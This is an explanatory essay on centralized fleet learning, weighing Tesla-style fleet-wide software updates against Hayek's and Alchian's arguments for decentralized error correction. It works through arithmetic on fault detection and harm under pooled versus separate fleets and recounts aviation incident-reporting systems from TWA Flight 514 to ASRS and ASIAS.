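# Centralized fleet learning: error correction by one operator that sees every deployment

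## The argument for a single operator that sees everything

In centralized fleet learning, one operator collects records from every copy of a system in use, looks through them for faults, and sends each improvement back to all the copies. The copies make up the fleet, and they may be cars, aircraft, computers or chatbot sessions, as long as they run the same design. Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, stated the idea plainly in October 2015, when the carmaker introduced its Autopilot driver-assistance software. "When one car learns something, they all learn it," he told reporters, as Fehrenbacher recorded in *How Tesla is ushering in the age of the learning car* (2015).

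An older account of error correction relies on many independent people or firms trying different things. The bad attempts lose money or customers, and others copy the good ones. If most errors disappear this way, a single operator is dangerous, because one wrong decision reaches every deployment and nobody is left who did something different.

Tesla's 2015 system illustrates the argument for a central operator. Each new car had a camera, a radar, twelve other sensors and a permanent wireless connection, which it used to send telemetry, or automatically reported data, back to Tesla. Tesla used the data to train its steering and lane-change algorithms, tested the results, and included them in the next over-the-air update, which cars received by network without visiting a workshop. Musk described each driver as an "expert trainer" for the whole fleet. A Tesla parked in a garage would gain as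 much from the data as one on the motorway, according to evo's *Tesla launches autopilot function, won’t build boring autonomous pods*.

*Tesla's Self-Driving Car Gets Smarter* (Nextgov, 2015) includes one owner's account of a car that tended to follow exit ramps off the interstate, so the owner had to hold the wheel against it. Over several days the pull weakened to a wiggle of perhaps six inches, then to a slight hesitation that needed no correction. This is one driver's impression, and the driver could not see what Tesla had changed. Tesla was also building high-precision maps from its customers' driving, so it may have improved its map of that road without learning anything about exit ramps in general.

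The argument for a single operator has four premises. Copies of one design share its faults. A fault that seldom shows in any one copy will show fairly often somewhere in a large fleet. An operator who receives records from the whole fleet can notice the recurrence sooner than someone who sees a small part of it. And that operator can change every copy quickly. The conclusion is that one operator will find and remove faults with less total harm than independent owners of the same number of copies would. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who writes on driverless-car liability, said in Stanford CIS's *Musk Says Tesla’s New Autopilot Could Have Saved Driver* that fleet learning would let the technology "progress much faster". At the time, at least 90,000 Autopilot cars were covering about 1.5 million miles a day. That mileage measures how much the operator could have seen, but not how many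 faults it found.

### Hayek and Alchian

The rival view has two main sources in economics, which make different arguments. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) argues against the idea that a central board could plan an economy. In Hayek's account, the facts needed for good decisions exist only as scattered and often contradictory fragments in the heads of separate people. Many of these facts concern local circumstances that change from day to day, such as an idle machine, a surplus stock or a half-empty cargo ship. Statistics cannot convey them to a central authority, because compiling statistics means lumping together items that differ in location, quality and other respects that may matter to the decision. Hayek concludes that decisions should rest with the "man on the spot", who learns what he needs to know about everywhere else from prices. When tin becomes scarce, for example,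 its price leads users to economize on it without learning whether a mine closed or a new use appeared.

Hayek conceded that for scientific knowledge, meaning knowledge of general rules, a body of well-chosen experts may be in the best position. A programming error in a car's braking software is a general fact in this sense, since the same code runs in Oslo and in Phoenix. The circumstances that trigger it may be entirely local, such as an odd junction, a habit of the drivers there, or a sign used in only one county. Hayek's argument therefore has less force against a single operator when the difficulty is finding the error in the code than when it is understanding the junction.

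Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argues without any premise about who knows what that workable practices can spread through an industry in which no one understands why they work. Under uncertainty, different actions have overlapping ranges of possible outcomes, so nobody can pick out the best action beforehand. Firms still act, and act differently. Those that make a profit survive, whatever their reasoning, while those that make losses disappear, and imitators copy what the survivors appear to have in common. In Alchian's illustration, thousands of travelers leave Chicago on roads they choose at random, and only one road has gasoline stations. Soon the only people still traveling are on that road, and an observer might credit them with foresight they never had. If one dispatcher had sent everyone down the same road, the outcome would have depended on the dispatcher's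 guess. The process therefore requires variation, which here means real differences in design or practice among independent operators.

Alchian's examples show two problems with this mechanism. First, survival may reflect luck. Alchian borrowed a calculation from the mathematician Émile Borel: if two million Parisians paired off to match coins, and each pair played until the early winner lost the lead, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years of eight-hour days. A firm with a long record may have been lucky in the same way. Second, selection corrects errors by letting the people who hold them fail, as when Alchian's travelers on the wrong roads run out of gas. That is tolerable when failure means a closed shop, but much less so when it means a crash with passengers aboard. This second problem is the best reason to want a method that learns from a fault before the fault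 ruins anyone.

### Five steps of correction

Correcting an error involves several tasks, and the case for a central operator is stronger for some than for others. Correcting a fault such as the pull toward exit ramps would require five.

1. **Observe.** Somebody or something must record the event. Here the central claim is strong. Telemetry can capture a near miss, an event that could have caused an accident but did not, where a private owner would shrug and drive on.
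2. **Recognise a pattern.** One swerve is a curiosity and forty at similar ramps are a fault. The claim is strongest at this step, because the forty swerves may belong to forty owners who never meet. The saving in time depends on the size of the fleet and the rate of the fault.
3. **Diagnose.** Someone must find the cause. The operator has more data than an outsider and usually has the source code. It also has one engineering team with one set of assumptions, and if the assumptions are wrong, more records of the same kind may not reveal it. Rivals with different designs supply a comparison that a uniform fleet lacks.
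4. **Change.** Someone must devise a remedy that causes no new trouble. Sheer size gives the operator little advantage in having the right idea. Ten independent firms will probably try more remedies than one firm will, though they may repeat one another's failures.
5. **Distribute.** The remedy must reach every copy. A central operator can do this in hours or days, where independent owners may delay for years. It can start with a staged rollout, sending the update to a small part of the fleet and widening it only if nothing goes wrong, and it can order a rollback to the earlier version. The same channel will carry a bad change just as fast.

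So the central operator's advantage lies mainly in noticing faults and delivering remedies. Hayek and Alchian wrote chiefly about the step in between, working out what is wrong and what would be better.

### Three meanings of "centralized"

People who argue about centralization often mean different things by it. Pooled observation means collecting incident reports or recorded data from many deployments in one place, whoever owns them. Central correction means one body decides on a fix and applies it to every copy. Common software means every copy runs the same program, so a fault in one copy is present in all of them.

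An industry can have pooled observation, central correction or common software without having the other two. Airlines pool their incident reports but keep separate fleets. A robotaxi company has all three. An open-weight AI model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, is common software, but its developer can't observe or correct the copies.

The benefits and dangers come from different arrangements. Pooled observation allows early detection. Central correction allows quick repair, which common software makes easier because one fix fits every copy. But common software also exposes a fleet to common-mode failure, in which many copies fail in the same way from the same cause. Pooled observation could in principle provide early detection without that exposure, as it does for the airlines.

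In practice, centralized information and centralized decision-making tend to arrive together. Brynjolfsson and Benzell (2018), in *The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy*, treat the two as distinct and argue that the first makes the second easier. An operator that can already see every deployment will find it natural to start making decisions for them too.

### Telemetry as an answer to Hayek

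Supporters of a single operator have two good replies to Hayek, and the more obvious is that the facts have changed. In 1945 nobody could send everything a shopkeeper knew to a head office. Sensors and logs now record much of what only the person on the spot used to know, item by item, with times and locations, so detail no longer has to be lost in statistics. The economist Daron Acemoglu raised the possibility that AI alters the terms of Hayek's critique, though he was doubtful enough of planning to call the critique powerful (Acemoglu, 2023). Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) turned the question into a formal model in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*.

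Their model has a headquarters and local managers, like the head office of a café chain and the people who run its cafés. Each manager has a physical asset and the local knowledge that makes it useful. When nobody can transfer the knowledge, total output is higher if managers own the assets, because ownership rewards them for learning about their neighborhood. That is Hayek's conclusion. When AI lets headquarters acquire the knowledge, coordination begins to count. Let λ be the factor by which joint direction from headquarters multiplies the return on a manager's effort, and let α, between 0 and 1, be the share of that return (before any such multiplication) that a manager could obtain alone. With two managers, central ownership is certain to be better if

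λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters may also be unable to digest everything it receives. If there are N similar managers and headquarters can process the affairs of only K of them, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With a hundred managers and α at 0.2, a headquarters that can process ten of them meets the condition only if coordination multiplies returns by at least about 12. If it can process all hundred, the required factor falls to about 1.2. These are sufficient conditions, so central ownership can be better even where they fail. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to raise K, which would widen the range of cases in which the center should decide. Their examples include Walmart, which began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987 and later had central managers, rather than store managers, choose what each store would stock.

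This is useful support for the premise that local knowledge can be transferred, but weaker support for central error correction. The model concerns who should own assets so that people invest effort, and it does not account for the possibility that headquarters is mistaken. The evidence that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assemble on rising concentration and firm size likewise shows firms centralizing, but not that they make fewer mistakes as a result. The two economists acknowledge that machine-learning systems can fail in rare situations for which they have little data, that some decisions cannot wait for a distant controller, and that local judgment may do better in turbulent periods. Many safety faults arise in rare situations. The workshop slides of Hitzig and Brynjolfsson (2025) also show a relevant interest, listing OpenAI, which operates a very large fleet, as one of Hitzig's affiliations.

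In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a reply to the paper, Goldfarb doubts that AI will lead to centralization. In a franchise, the knowledge that is hard to articulate is often at headquarters, in marketing and supply chains, while the local work follows a manual. AI could give franchisees the headquarters' skill, and they might then do without headquarters. Goldfarb is persuasive about skills of that kind, but fleet learning also depends on records of what happened to a hundred thousand other cars, which a small operator does not get by having a clever model.

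Hayek's later work raises an objection that is harder to answer with telemetry. Hayek (2002), in *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, the English text of a 1968 lecture, argued that competition brings out facts that would otherwise remain unknown or unused. Telemetry can gather only what the fleet has experienced, so it contains no data on a design that no copy has run.

### Experiments under one roof

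The central side's other reply is that an operator can create variation on purpose. Autopilot director Sterling Anderson said Tesla's engineers could load new software ideas onto customers' cars without the customers knowing, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Director Makes Several Interesting Comments* (2016). Internet companies have gone much further. In an A/B test, the operator randomly assigns users to the existing version or a changed one and compares the results. Microsoft's search engine Bing runs more than 10,000 experiments a year, according to *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of a book on the method (Kohavi, Tang and Xu, 2020).

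Such trials have some of the advantages that Alchian saw in markets. Nobody has to predict which ideas will succeed, which is useful because only a third of the ideas that Microsoft tested improved the measure they were meant to improve. Nobody has to understand why an idea succeeds either, since experiments "tell you which variant won, not why", as Kohavi (2016) put it on a slide. Trials also have an advantage over markets, where Alchian argued that nobody can compare the result of an action with that of its alternative if the environment is changing. A randomized trial runs both at the same time on similar users, so the comparison is sound even if the world changes the next day.

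A single operator may not tolerate much variety. In 2012 a Bing employee proposed a longer headline for advertisements. The idea sat in a backlog for over six months because no one thought it important, until a developer tried it because it was easy to code. Revenue rose 12 percent, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone. Central testing showed the idea's value within hours, but the company's priorities had almost kept it from being tested. Alchian illustrates a related problem with a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can crawl to the top of its own rock and still be far below the top of the mound. Similarly, ten thousand small modifications of one design may all be worse than a very different design.

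The strongest reply is that an operator judges all its experiments by a measure of success it has chosen itself, and it may choose badly. Kohavi, Tang and Xu recommend settling on a single measure, which can be a weighted combination if necessary. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (2012), by Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, describes a Bing experiment in which a bug gave users very bad search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10 percent and revenue per user by more than 30 percent, because people had to search again and the advertisements looked better beside the useless results. Bing's executives judged progress by two goals, share of queries and revenue. The bug was severe enough for the team to see that the figures were misleading, and Bing made sessions per user a key part of its criterion, reasoning that satisfied people come back. The team could easily have mistaken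 a slight worsening that raised the same figures for an improvement and shipped it. In *Measuring Metrics* (2016), Bing's researchers acknowledge that they still found it difficult to choose measures that track long-term goals after five years of work.

In his 1968 lecture, Hayek said that an organization serves a "uniform hierarchy of ends", while a market serves the separate and conflicting ends of everyone in it. Supporters of a single operator can answer that Alchian's market also has a single criterion, profit, but profit adds up the choices of customers who each apply their own standard and can take their business elsewhere. Bing's team dismissed the revenue figures because it expected users who got bad results to drift to a competing search engine, which would reduce their long-run value. An operator with no competitor would lose much of that warning, because its customers would go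 on searching twice instead of leaving, and someone outside the company would have to notice.

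## How pooling changes detection time and harm

Simple arithmetic shows how much sooner a large fleet finds a fault, and how little of that gain depends on having one owner. Suppose a fault causes harmful events at random, at an average rate of λ per mile, in every vehicle that runs the design. A fleet that drives M miles a month will suffer λM events a month, so the average gap between events is 1/(λM) months. If engineers need k events before they recognise a pattern, they wait through k such gaps, and the expected detection time in months is

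k/(λM).

By then k events have happened. The fault goes on causing events at the same rate for the D months that the engineers need to devise a remedy and install it everywhere, which adds λMD. Expected harm before the fix is therefore

k + λMD.

Suppose a fault causes one event per million miles, engineers need five events to recognise the pattern, and a remedy then takes two months. A fleet that drives 10 million miles a month has ten events a month, so its engineers recognise the pattern in half a month. The fleet suffers five events before then and 20 more during the two months the remedy takes, for a total of 25. If the same traffic were split among ten fleets that all had the fault and shared no information, each would drive 1 million miles and have one event a month. Each would take five months to recognise the pattern and suffer 5 + 2 = 7 events, for a total of 70 across the ten fleets.

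If the ten fleets send their reports to a common pool, the pool receives ten events a month and the pattern appears after half a month. Each owner then needs two months for the remedy, so the total is again 25 events. Pooling the reports therefore removes the whole disadvantage of having separate owners.

Rivals may be willing to share conclusions but not raw reports. Suppose each firm keeps its reports private until it has recognised the fault, then warns the others. Some fleets collect their five events early by chance, and the first does so after about 2.2 months on average. The total is then about 42.

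| Arrangement | Months to detection | Events before the fix |
|---|---|---|
| One fleet of 10 million miles a month | 0.5 | 25 |
| Ten fleets that share every report | 0.5 | 25 |
| Ten fleets that share only conclusions | 2.2 | 42 |
| Ten fleets that share nothing | 5 | 70 |

More generally, n equal fleets that share nothing have nk + λMD events, where M is now their combined mileage. Pooling saves (n − 1)k events, or 45 in the example. The saving is the same for common and rare faults, but it is a much larger share of the total for rare ones. A fault ten times as common would cause 205 events in one pooled fleet and 250 in ten separate ones. A fault ten times as rare would cause 7 and 52, and each separate fleet would need more than four years to recognise it.

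In the single fleet, four fifths of the harm comes after detection. Halving the number of events that engineers need to detect the fault would prevent two or three events, while halving the repair time would prevent ten. Real fleets have reached this size. The robotaxi company Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026, and the total reached 271.3 million three months later, an increase of about 17 million miles a month. At that pace, the example fault would produce its first five events in nine days and another 34 during a two-month repair. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates expected failures for chatbots in the same way, by multiplying the number of queries by the chance of failure per query.

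A single owner may still have an advantage over a pool in repair time. If the ten independent owners took four months instead of two to install the remedy, they would still detect the problem in half a month by sharing reports, but the total would rise from 25 to 45.

### When five reports are not enough

The formulas assume that every event reaches the people looking for the pattern. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, cites an estimate that 25 percent of injuries and 60 percent of crashes on American roads go unreported. If only a fraction r of events is reported, k/r events happen before detection. With r at 40 percent, harm in the single fleet rises from 25 to 32.5.

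Telemetry gives a single operator an advantage here, because rival firms may not share all their events. Suppose the ten fleets record all their own events but share only one in ten. The pool then needs 50 events to collect five reports, and the total returns to 70, the same as with no sharing. A pool of ten firms therefore helps only if its members report more than a tenth of their events. To allow for gaps of this size in drug-safety reporting, *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* recommends repeating the calculation with the number of known cases multiplied by up to ten.

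Recording near misses reduces total harm, because they provide reports without harm. If nine near misses accompany every harmful event, and engineers recognise them as signs of the same fault, five reports will include only half a harmful event on average. Harm in the single fleet then falls from 25 to 20.5. Total harm across ten fleets that share nothing falls much more, from 70 to 25. Good recording within each firm can therefore replace a good deal of sharing between firms.

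Five events may also be too few to show a fault, because cars swerve and crash for many reasons. Drug safety researchers usually calculate how likely the observed number of cases would be by chance, given the background rate and the number of people exposed. Suppose the fault causes one event per million miles, similar events from other causes happen three times per million miles, and engineers act only when the total exceeds the expected background number by three standard deviations. After m million miles, they expect 3m background events, with a standard deviation of √(3m), and the fault has added m more. The excess reaches the threshold when m = 3√(3m), which is after 27 million miles.

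The engineers now need 27 events from the fault instead of five, which takes 27 million miles. One fleet detects the fault in 2.7 months and has 47 events. Ten separate fleets take 27 months each and have 290 events in all. Similar events in the background therefore make pooling more valuable, provided somebody knows their rate.

In practice, the threshold for stopping rises with exposure. *Efficacy and safety of venous angioplasty of the extracranial veins*, the protocol for a multiple sclerosis trial, calls for investigators to consider stopping after two serious adverse events among 13 to 27 patients, but only after ten among 158 to 177. The aim is to stop when the true rate of these events is at least 90 percent likely to exceed 4 percent.

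The calculation also assumes that the fault is equally common everywhere. Dropping that assumption makes Hayek's objection precise. If all the events from the example fault happen in one region with a tenth of the traffic, they occur there at a rate of ten per million miles. By the same rough rule, a local owner who drives 1 million miles a month in that region would notice in about eight days. A central operator that watches only the overall rate would see four events per million miles instead of the expected three, and would still need 2.7 months. It could match the local owner by sorting its records by region, but someone has to think of doing so. The more ways the operator sorts its records, the more chance clusters it will find.

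The formulas also assume that the remedy works. Suppose half of all remedies fail, and engineers learn of a failure only by collecting another five events. A single fleet that tries one remedy at a time will need two attempts on average, which doubles harm to 50. If the ten owners share reports but each tries a different remedy, about half will succeed at once. The rest will together suffer five more events before they recognise the failure, and about ten more while they copy a remedy that worked. Total harm is then about 40. A single operator that could devise ten remedies could do equally well by trying each on a different part of its fleet.

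### What a clean record rules out

An operator would also like to know about faults that have not caused any events yet. If an event has rate λ, the chance of driving n miles without one is about e^(−λn). That chance falls to 5 percent when λn is about 3. After n miles without the event, then, the operator can be 95 percent confident that its rate is below

3/n per mile.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. In the example, a month without an event puts the limit at 0.3 events per million miles for the large fleet and 3 per million for a small one. The small fleet therefore cannot rule out a fault that occurs once per million miles, and it has a 37 percent chance of going a month without seeing it. For the large fleet, that chance is about 1 in 20,000.

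Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to deaths. American drivers were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. At Waymo's pace in the spring of 2026, it would take about 16 months. Reaching that mileage is not enough on its own, because the calculation applies only if no deaths have occurred.

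A count of zero is only as reliable as the search that produced it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies to subgroups, where n is the number of observations in the subgroup. If a fleet drives 1 percent of its miles in snow, the upper limit on its fault rate in snow is a hundred times higher than its overall limit.

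An operator that uses fleet learning to improve its software every few weeks keeps replacing the system whose record it has been building. All the past miles are certain to count as evidence about the current version only if nothing relevant has changed, which *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, describes as the best possible case. Miles on the old version are still some evidence about the new one, but nobody can say exactly how much without knowing what the update affected.

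Another limit of the rule of three is that it covers only one named event. A thousand kinds of fault could each fall below the rule's bound and still add up to a serious risk. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for bounding the total chance that the next session will show a kind of failure not seen before. The method builds on an older estimate of that chance, which is the share of observations that belong to kinds seen exactly once. If 40 kinds of failure have each appeared once in 1,000 sessions, the estimated chance that the next session will show a new kind is about 4 percent.

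The team tested its method on about 5,000 real sessions with AI coding agents, after sorting the failures into 538 categories with the help of a language model. On average, the method needed 3,045 sessions to establish with 95 percent confidence that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10 percent. By the rule of three, 30 sessions without a specific failure are enough to put the same limit on that failure. Setting the limit for new kinds of failure took about a hundred times as many sessions, which is a strong argument for pooling records from as many deployments as possible.

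### What variation provides

The comparison so far assumes that every fleet has the same fault. If each design instead has it independently with probability p, expected harm is 25p events for the single fleet and 70p for ten fleets that share nothing, so variation does not lower the average. At p = 10 percent, that is 2.5 and 7 events. Even if the ten fleets share every report, their expected harm is about 5.3 events, roughly twice the single fleet's, because ten designs are more likely to include a faulty one and somebody has to collect five events whether the fault is in one fleet or all ten.

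Variation makes a large number of events less likely. The single fleet has a 10 percent chance of having 25 events. Ten fleets that share nothing reach that total only if at least four of them have the fault, which happens about 1.3 percent of the time. The chance that all ten have it is one in ten billion, but that figure assumes their faults are independent, and one component from a shared supplier could invalidate it.

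Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, reached a similar result for governments by comparing people in authority to investment managers. If one manager invests all the money instead of many managers each investing a part, the average return is the same but returns are more volatile. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, found that the quality of managers also varies more over time when fewer people appoint them. Neither result includes the benefit of pooled records, which also lowers the single fleet's average in the example.

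Volatility does the most damage when losses beyond some point are hard to recover from. In Sah's example, a country that loses its credit rating abandons projects already under way and pays more to borrow for years. If a shared fault stopped every vehicle in a city's only transport fleet, the effect would be similar, because people could not get to work to repair anything else.

Halting a faulty fleet is also less disruptive when competitors don't share the fault. If the single operator halts its fleet as soon as it recognises the pattern, harm falls from 25 events to 5, but customers lose 20 million miles of travel while they wait for the remedy. When one small fleet halts, its customers lose at most 2 million miles, and they can make many of those journeys with a competitor. An operator or regulator that would have to halt everything has a strong reason to wait for more evidence, and in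 the single fleet each month of waiting leads to ten more events.

The remaining benefit is being able to compare designs. An operator whose cars have all had a fault from the beginning may see four crashes per million miles and assume that rate is normal. If nine other designs have three, somebody will ask why the tenth has four. A single operator can compare each new version with the last, more easily with a staged rollout, but this won't expose a fault present in every version. Comparison between small fleets is slow, however, and at 1 million miles a month, the difference would take 27 months to detect by the rule used earlier.

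### Blind spots

Waiting for more events helps only if the people examining them can recognise the fault. Suppose a detector, which may be an engineering team or a piece of monitoring software, recognises a fraction q of all types of fault. The chance that at least one of n independent detectors recognises a given type is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

One detector with q at 80 percent misses a fifth of all types, however many records it receives. Five detectors with q at 40 percent, if they miss types independently, together miss 0.6^5, or 8 percent, and catch 92 percent. If all five miss the same types, perhaps because their engineers trained at the same schools or bought the same software, they catch 40 percent, half as many as the single detector.

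Most real cases will lie between these extremes. Suppose the five detectors agree completely on some types of fault and judge the rest independently. The single detector does better once they agree on more than about 23 percent of types, so a modest overlap cancels the advantage of having five. Experiments are needed to find out whether rivals make different mistakes, and testing each detector separately cannot settle it. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes a related result for systems that fail only when every component fails. If the components' failures may depend on one another in any way, failure-free tests of the separate components give no more assurance than testing the whole system.

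### One approval or all

Someone also has to act on what a detector finds, and the rule for deciding whether to act matters as much as the number of detectors. Sah and Stiglitz compared two such rules in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986). In what they call a polyarchy, either of two managers can adopt a project alone. In a hierarchy, both must approve it.

If each manager independently accepts a proposal with probability f, the polyarchy adopts it with probability 1 − (1 − f)², and the hierarchy with probability f². If each manager accepts 80 percent of good proposals and 10 percent of bad ones, the polyarchy adopts 96 percent of the good and 19 percent of the bad, while the hierarchy adopts 64 percent of the good and 1 percent of the bad. The polyarchy then does better, provided that good and bad proposals are equally common and the loss from a bad one equals the gain from a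 good one. If the managers accept 30 percent of bad proposals instead, the polyarchy adopts 51 percent of them and the hierarchy 9 percent, and the hierarchy does better. The two perform equally well when a manager is as likely to accept a bad proposal as to reject a good one.

The polyarchy does better with unfamiliar ideas, because even experts tend to reject them. Sah points out that almost every large office-equipment company failed to see a market for photocopying, and that Xerox was the exception. If a single company had decided for the whole industry, the idea would probably have failed.

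A single operator can copy the hierarchy by requiring several people to approve each update. Sah's analysis of committees suggests how many approvals to require. A simple majority is best when members are as likely to reject a good proposal as to accept a bad one and the proposals would break even on average. If the proposals would lose on average, the committee should require more votes. The low success rate of Microsoft's experiments suggests that software updates may need more than a simple majority, though many of the failed ideas may have been harmless.

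When every reviewer must approve an update, any one of them can block it. Five independent reviewers who each recognise 40 percent of faulty updates would together block 92 percent of them. If each also objected to 5 percent of sound updates, together they would block 23 percent of those. Reviews also take time and money, and Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, account for the cost of evaluation when calculating the best number of reviewers. If a review delays the repair of a known fault by a month, the single fleet in the example has another ten events. This is a good reason to require more approvals for a new feature than for a repair.

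## Aviation's shared incident reports

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountain about 25 nautical miles short of Dulles airport, outside Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975) traced the crash to a phrase that the pilots and the air traffic controller understood differently. Investigators found no fault in the Boeing 727 that contributed to the crash.

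The controller cleared the crew for an approach when they were 44 miles out at 7,000 feet, but gave no minimum altitude. The captain believed a controller would state a limit if there were high ground ahead, so he took the clearance as permission to descend straight to 1,800 feet. The controller believed the crew were navigating for themselves and would keep to the altitudes on their chart. The chart's overhead map gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for part of the approach. Its side view, which the crew seem to have relied on, covered only the last six miles and gave 1,800 feet. About half an hour earlier, the pilot of another airline's flight had doubted a similar clearance, asked for the minimum altitude, and landed safely.

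United Airlines had learned of the hazard six weeks before the crash. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, names the airline in its account of the accident, *Trans World Airlines Flight 514, N54328*. A United crew made the same early descent on the same approach, missed the mountain, and realised the mistake only when they reviewed the chart after landing. United had recently begun inviting pilots to report such events without fear of punishment, and this crew did. The airline contacted the Dulles tower and understood that controllers would in future give the clearance at about 30 miles, still farther out than the mountain. It also asked several of its pilots to read the chart, and all read it correctly.

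United concluded that it did not need to make recommendations to the FAA. It sent its own pilots a notice warning that "cleared for approach" generally left them responsible for their own altitude, but it did not warn other airlines. Its test was weak evidence that the chart was safe. If one pilot in twenty misread the chart, five pilots in a row would still read it correctly 77 percent of the time.

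The crash was a failure of central correction as well as a failure to share this near miss, which is the usual argument for pooled observation. The US Air Force and TWA had both told the FAA that pilots might take "cleared for the approach" as permission to descend without restriction. The NTSB found that the FAA had known about the confusion for several years, and it listed the agency's failure to act as a contributing factor. The FAA also runs American air traffic control, so it could have changed the procedure at every airport.

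### The path of a report

Witnesses told the NTSB that pilots and controllers did not report unsafe conditions because they feared punishment. The FAA opened a reporting programme in the spring of 1975, but pilots who reported breaking a rule would have been confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. According to the National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009), the FAA decided that more people would report if NASA, which has no power to punish them, received and analysed the reports. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that the resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began work on April 15, 1976, with FAA funding.

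Anyone involved in flying can file a report, including pilots, controllers, flight attendants and mechanics. To encourage reports, the FAA offers limited immunity. It may still find that a person broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a certificate if the person filed within 10 days of the violation or of becoming aware of it. CFI Notebook's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, a guide for flight instructors, lists the other conditions: the violation must have been inadvertent, it must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and the FAA must not have found the person in violation during the previous five years.

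According to *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* (Hooey, 2021), two analysts, each with at least ten years' experience in a field such as flying or air traffic control, read every report within three to five days. They combine reports of the same event and remove the names of people and companies and any other identifying details. Selected reports go into a public database. If a report reveals a hazard that needs prompt attention, NASA sends an alert to an organisation that can deal with it, such as an airport, a chart publisher or the FAA.

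NASA does not verify the reports, and it cannot order anyone to act on an alert. By April 2026 it had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. One alert concerned a chart that showed an altitude of 2,000 feet instead of 3,000. The publisher found that it had missed the figure in a revision, issued a notice, and promised a corrected chart within two weeks.

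Another alert began when a pilot felt the wings oscillate in light turbulence. The aircraft had winglets (upturned wingtips) fitted after it left the factory. The FAA looked for similar cases, found about forty, and began a formal safety review. A private owner with one such aircraft could hardly have discovered that pattern.

### Reports, recorders and a common pool

ASRS receives only what people notice and choose to report. In the 1990s airlines began two programmes that gave them more information about their own flights. Under the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), which began for pilots in 1996, employees report their errors to their airline and the FAA without fear of punishment. Under Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA), an airline routinely downloads data from the recorders on its aircraft and searches them for unusual events. The recorders can capture a steep descent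 that the crew never thought worth reporting, but not what the pilots intended, which the written reports can explain.

Two airliner crashes in 1996, ValuJet 592 and TWA 800, killed 340 people. In response, a White House commission called for an 80 percent cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years. In 1997 the FAA and the industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) to pursue a similar goal. Its members studied past accidents, worked out which changes might have prevented them, and agreed on remedies, called safety enhancements, that airlines adopt voluntarily.

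CAST's early work drew on past accidents. To find hazards sooner, the FAA and the industry created the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS) in October 2007. It combines airlines' ASAP reports and FOQA data with radar tracks, weather records and other sources. MITRE, a research organisation that the airlines accepted as a neutral third party, operates the system. A board that includes government officials, airlines, manufacturers and unions must approve each study.

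According to the FAA (2020), airlines would at first contribute flight data only if it stayed on servers in their own data centres, which slowed analysis. They later agreed to store it centrally. By 2020 the programme had access to about 500,000 written reports and more than 31 million flight records, up from fewer than a million flight records in 2007.

Each airline still owns its data, and competitors cannot see it directly, according to ASIAS. Since 2010, airlines have been able to compare their own safety figures with an anonymous average for the others. An airline might learn that its pilots approach the runway too fast more often than average.

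### Terrain warnings that pilots doubted

The first ASIAS study was about equipment that airliners carry partly because of Flight 514. After that crash, the FAA required airliners to have a ground proximity warning system, which uses a radio altimeter to detect when the ground is getting closer too quickly. A later version, the terrain awareness and warning system, compares the aircraft's satellite position with a map of the terrain to detect obstacles ahead.

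Pilots flying in Northern California were reporting more terrain alerts that seemed wrong or too cautious. False alarms are dangerous because pilots may come to ignore real ones. A single airline with such reports might have suspected its own equipment or the way its crews flew. If several airlines' crews were getting the alerts in the same places, the cause was more likely the routes, the terrain or the design of the warning system.

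ASIAS analysts identified the conditions that set off alerts when aircraft were not in danger, which helped them find other places in the country where alerts were frequent. They finished the study in 2008, and CAST used it to develop remedies, adopting the first in 2009. ASIAS counts three safety enhancements from this work, whereas the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) mentions two aimed at unnecessary alerts. The FAA says pilots reported fewer such alerts afterwards but gives no figure, and some pilots may have just stopped reporting them.

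A large pool of data does not guarantee a quick remedy. ASIAS also began studying the risk of midair collision in 2008. At Denver, where aircraft on neighbouring approaches were setting off collision warnings, it took until 2022 to introduce an approach path angled three degrees away from the parallel runway. ASIAS describes this as the end of a decade-long effort. A delay this long could cancel much of the benefit of seeing the hazard early.

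### How much of the 83 percent belongs to pooling

The risk of death in US commercial aviation fell by 83 percent from 1998 to 2008. The FAA credits CAST's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities" but does not say how much each contributed.

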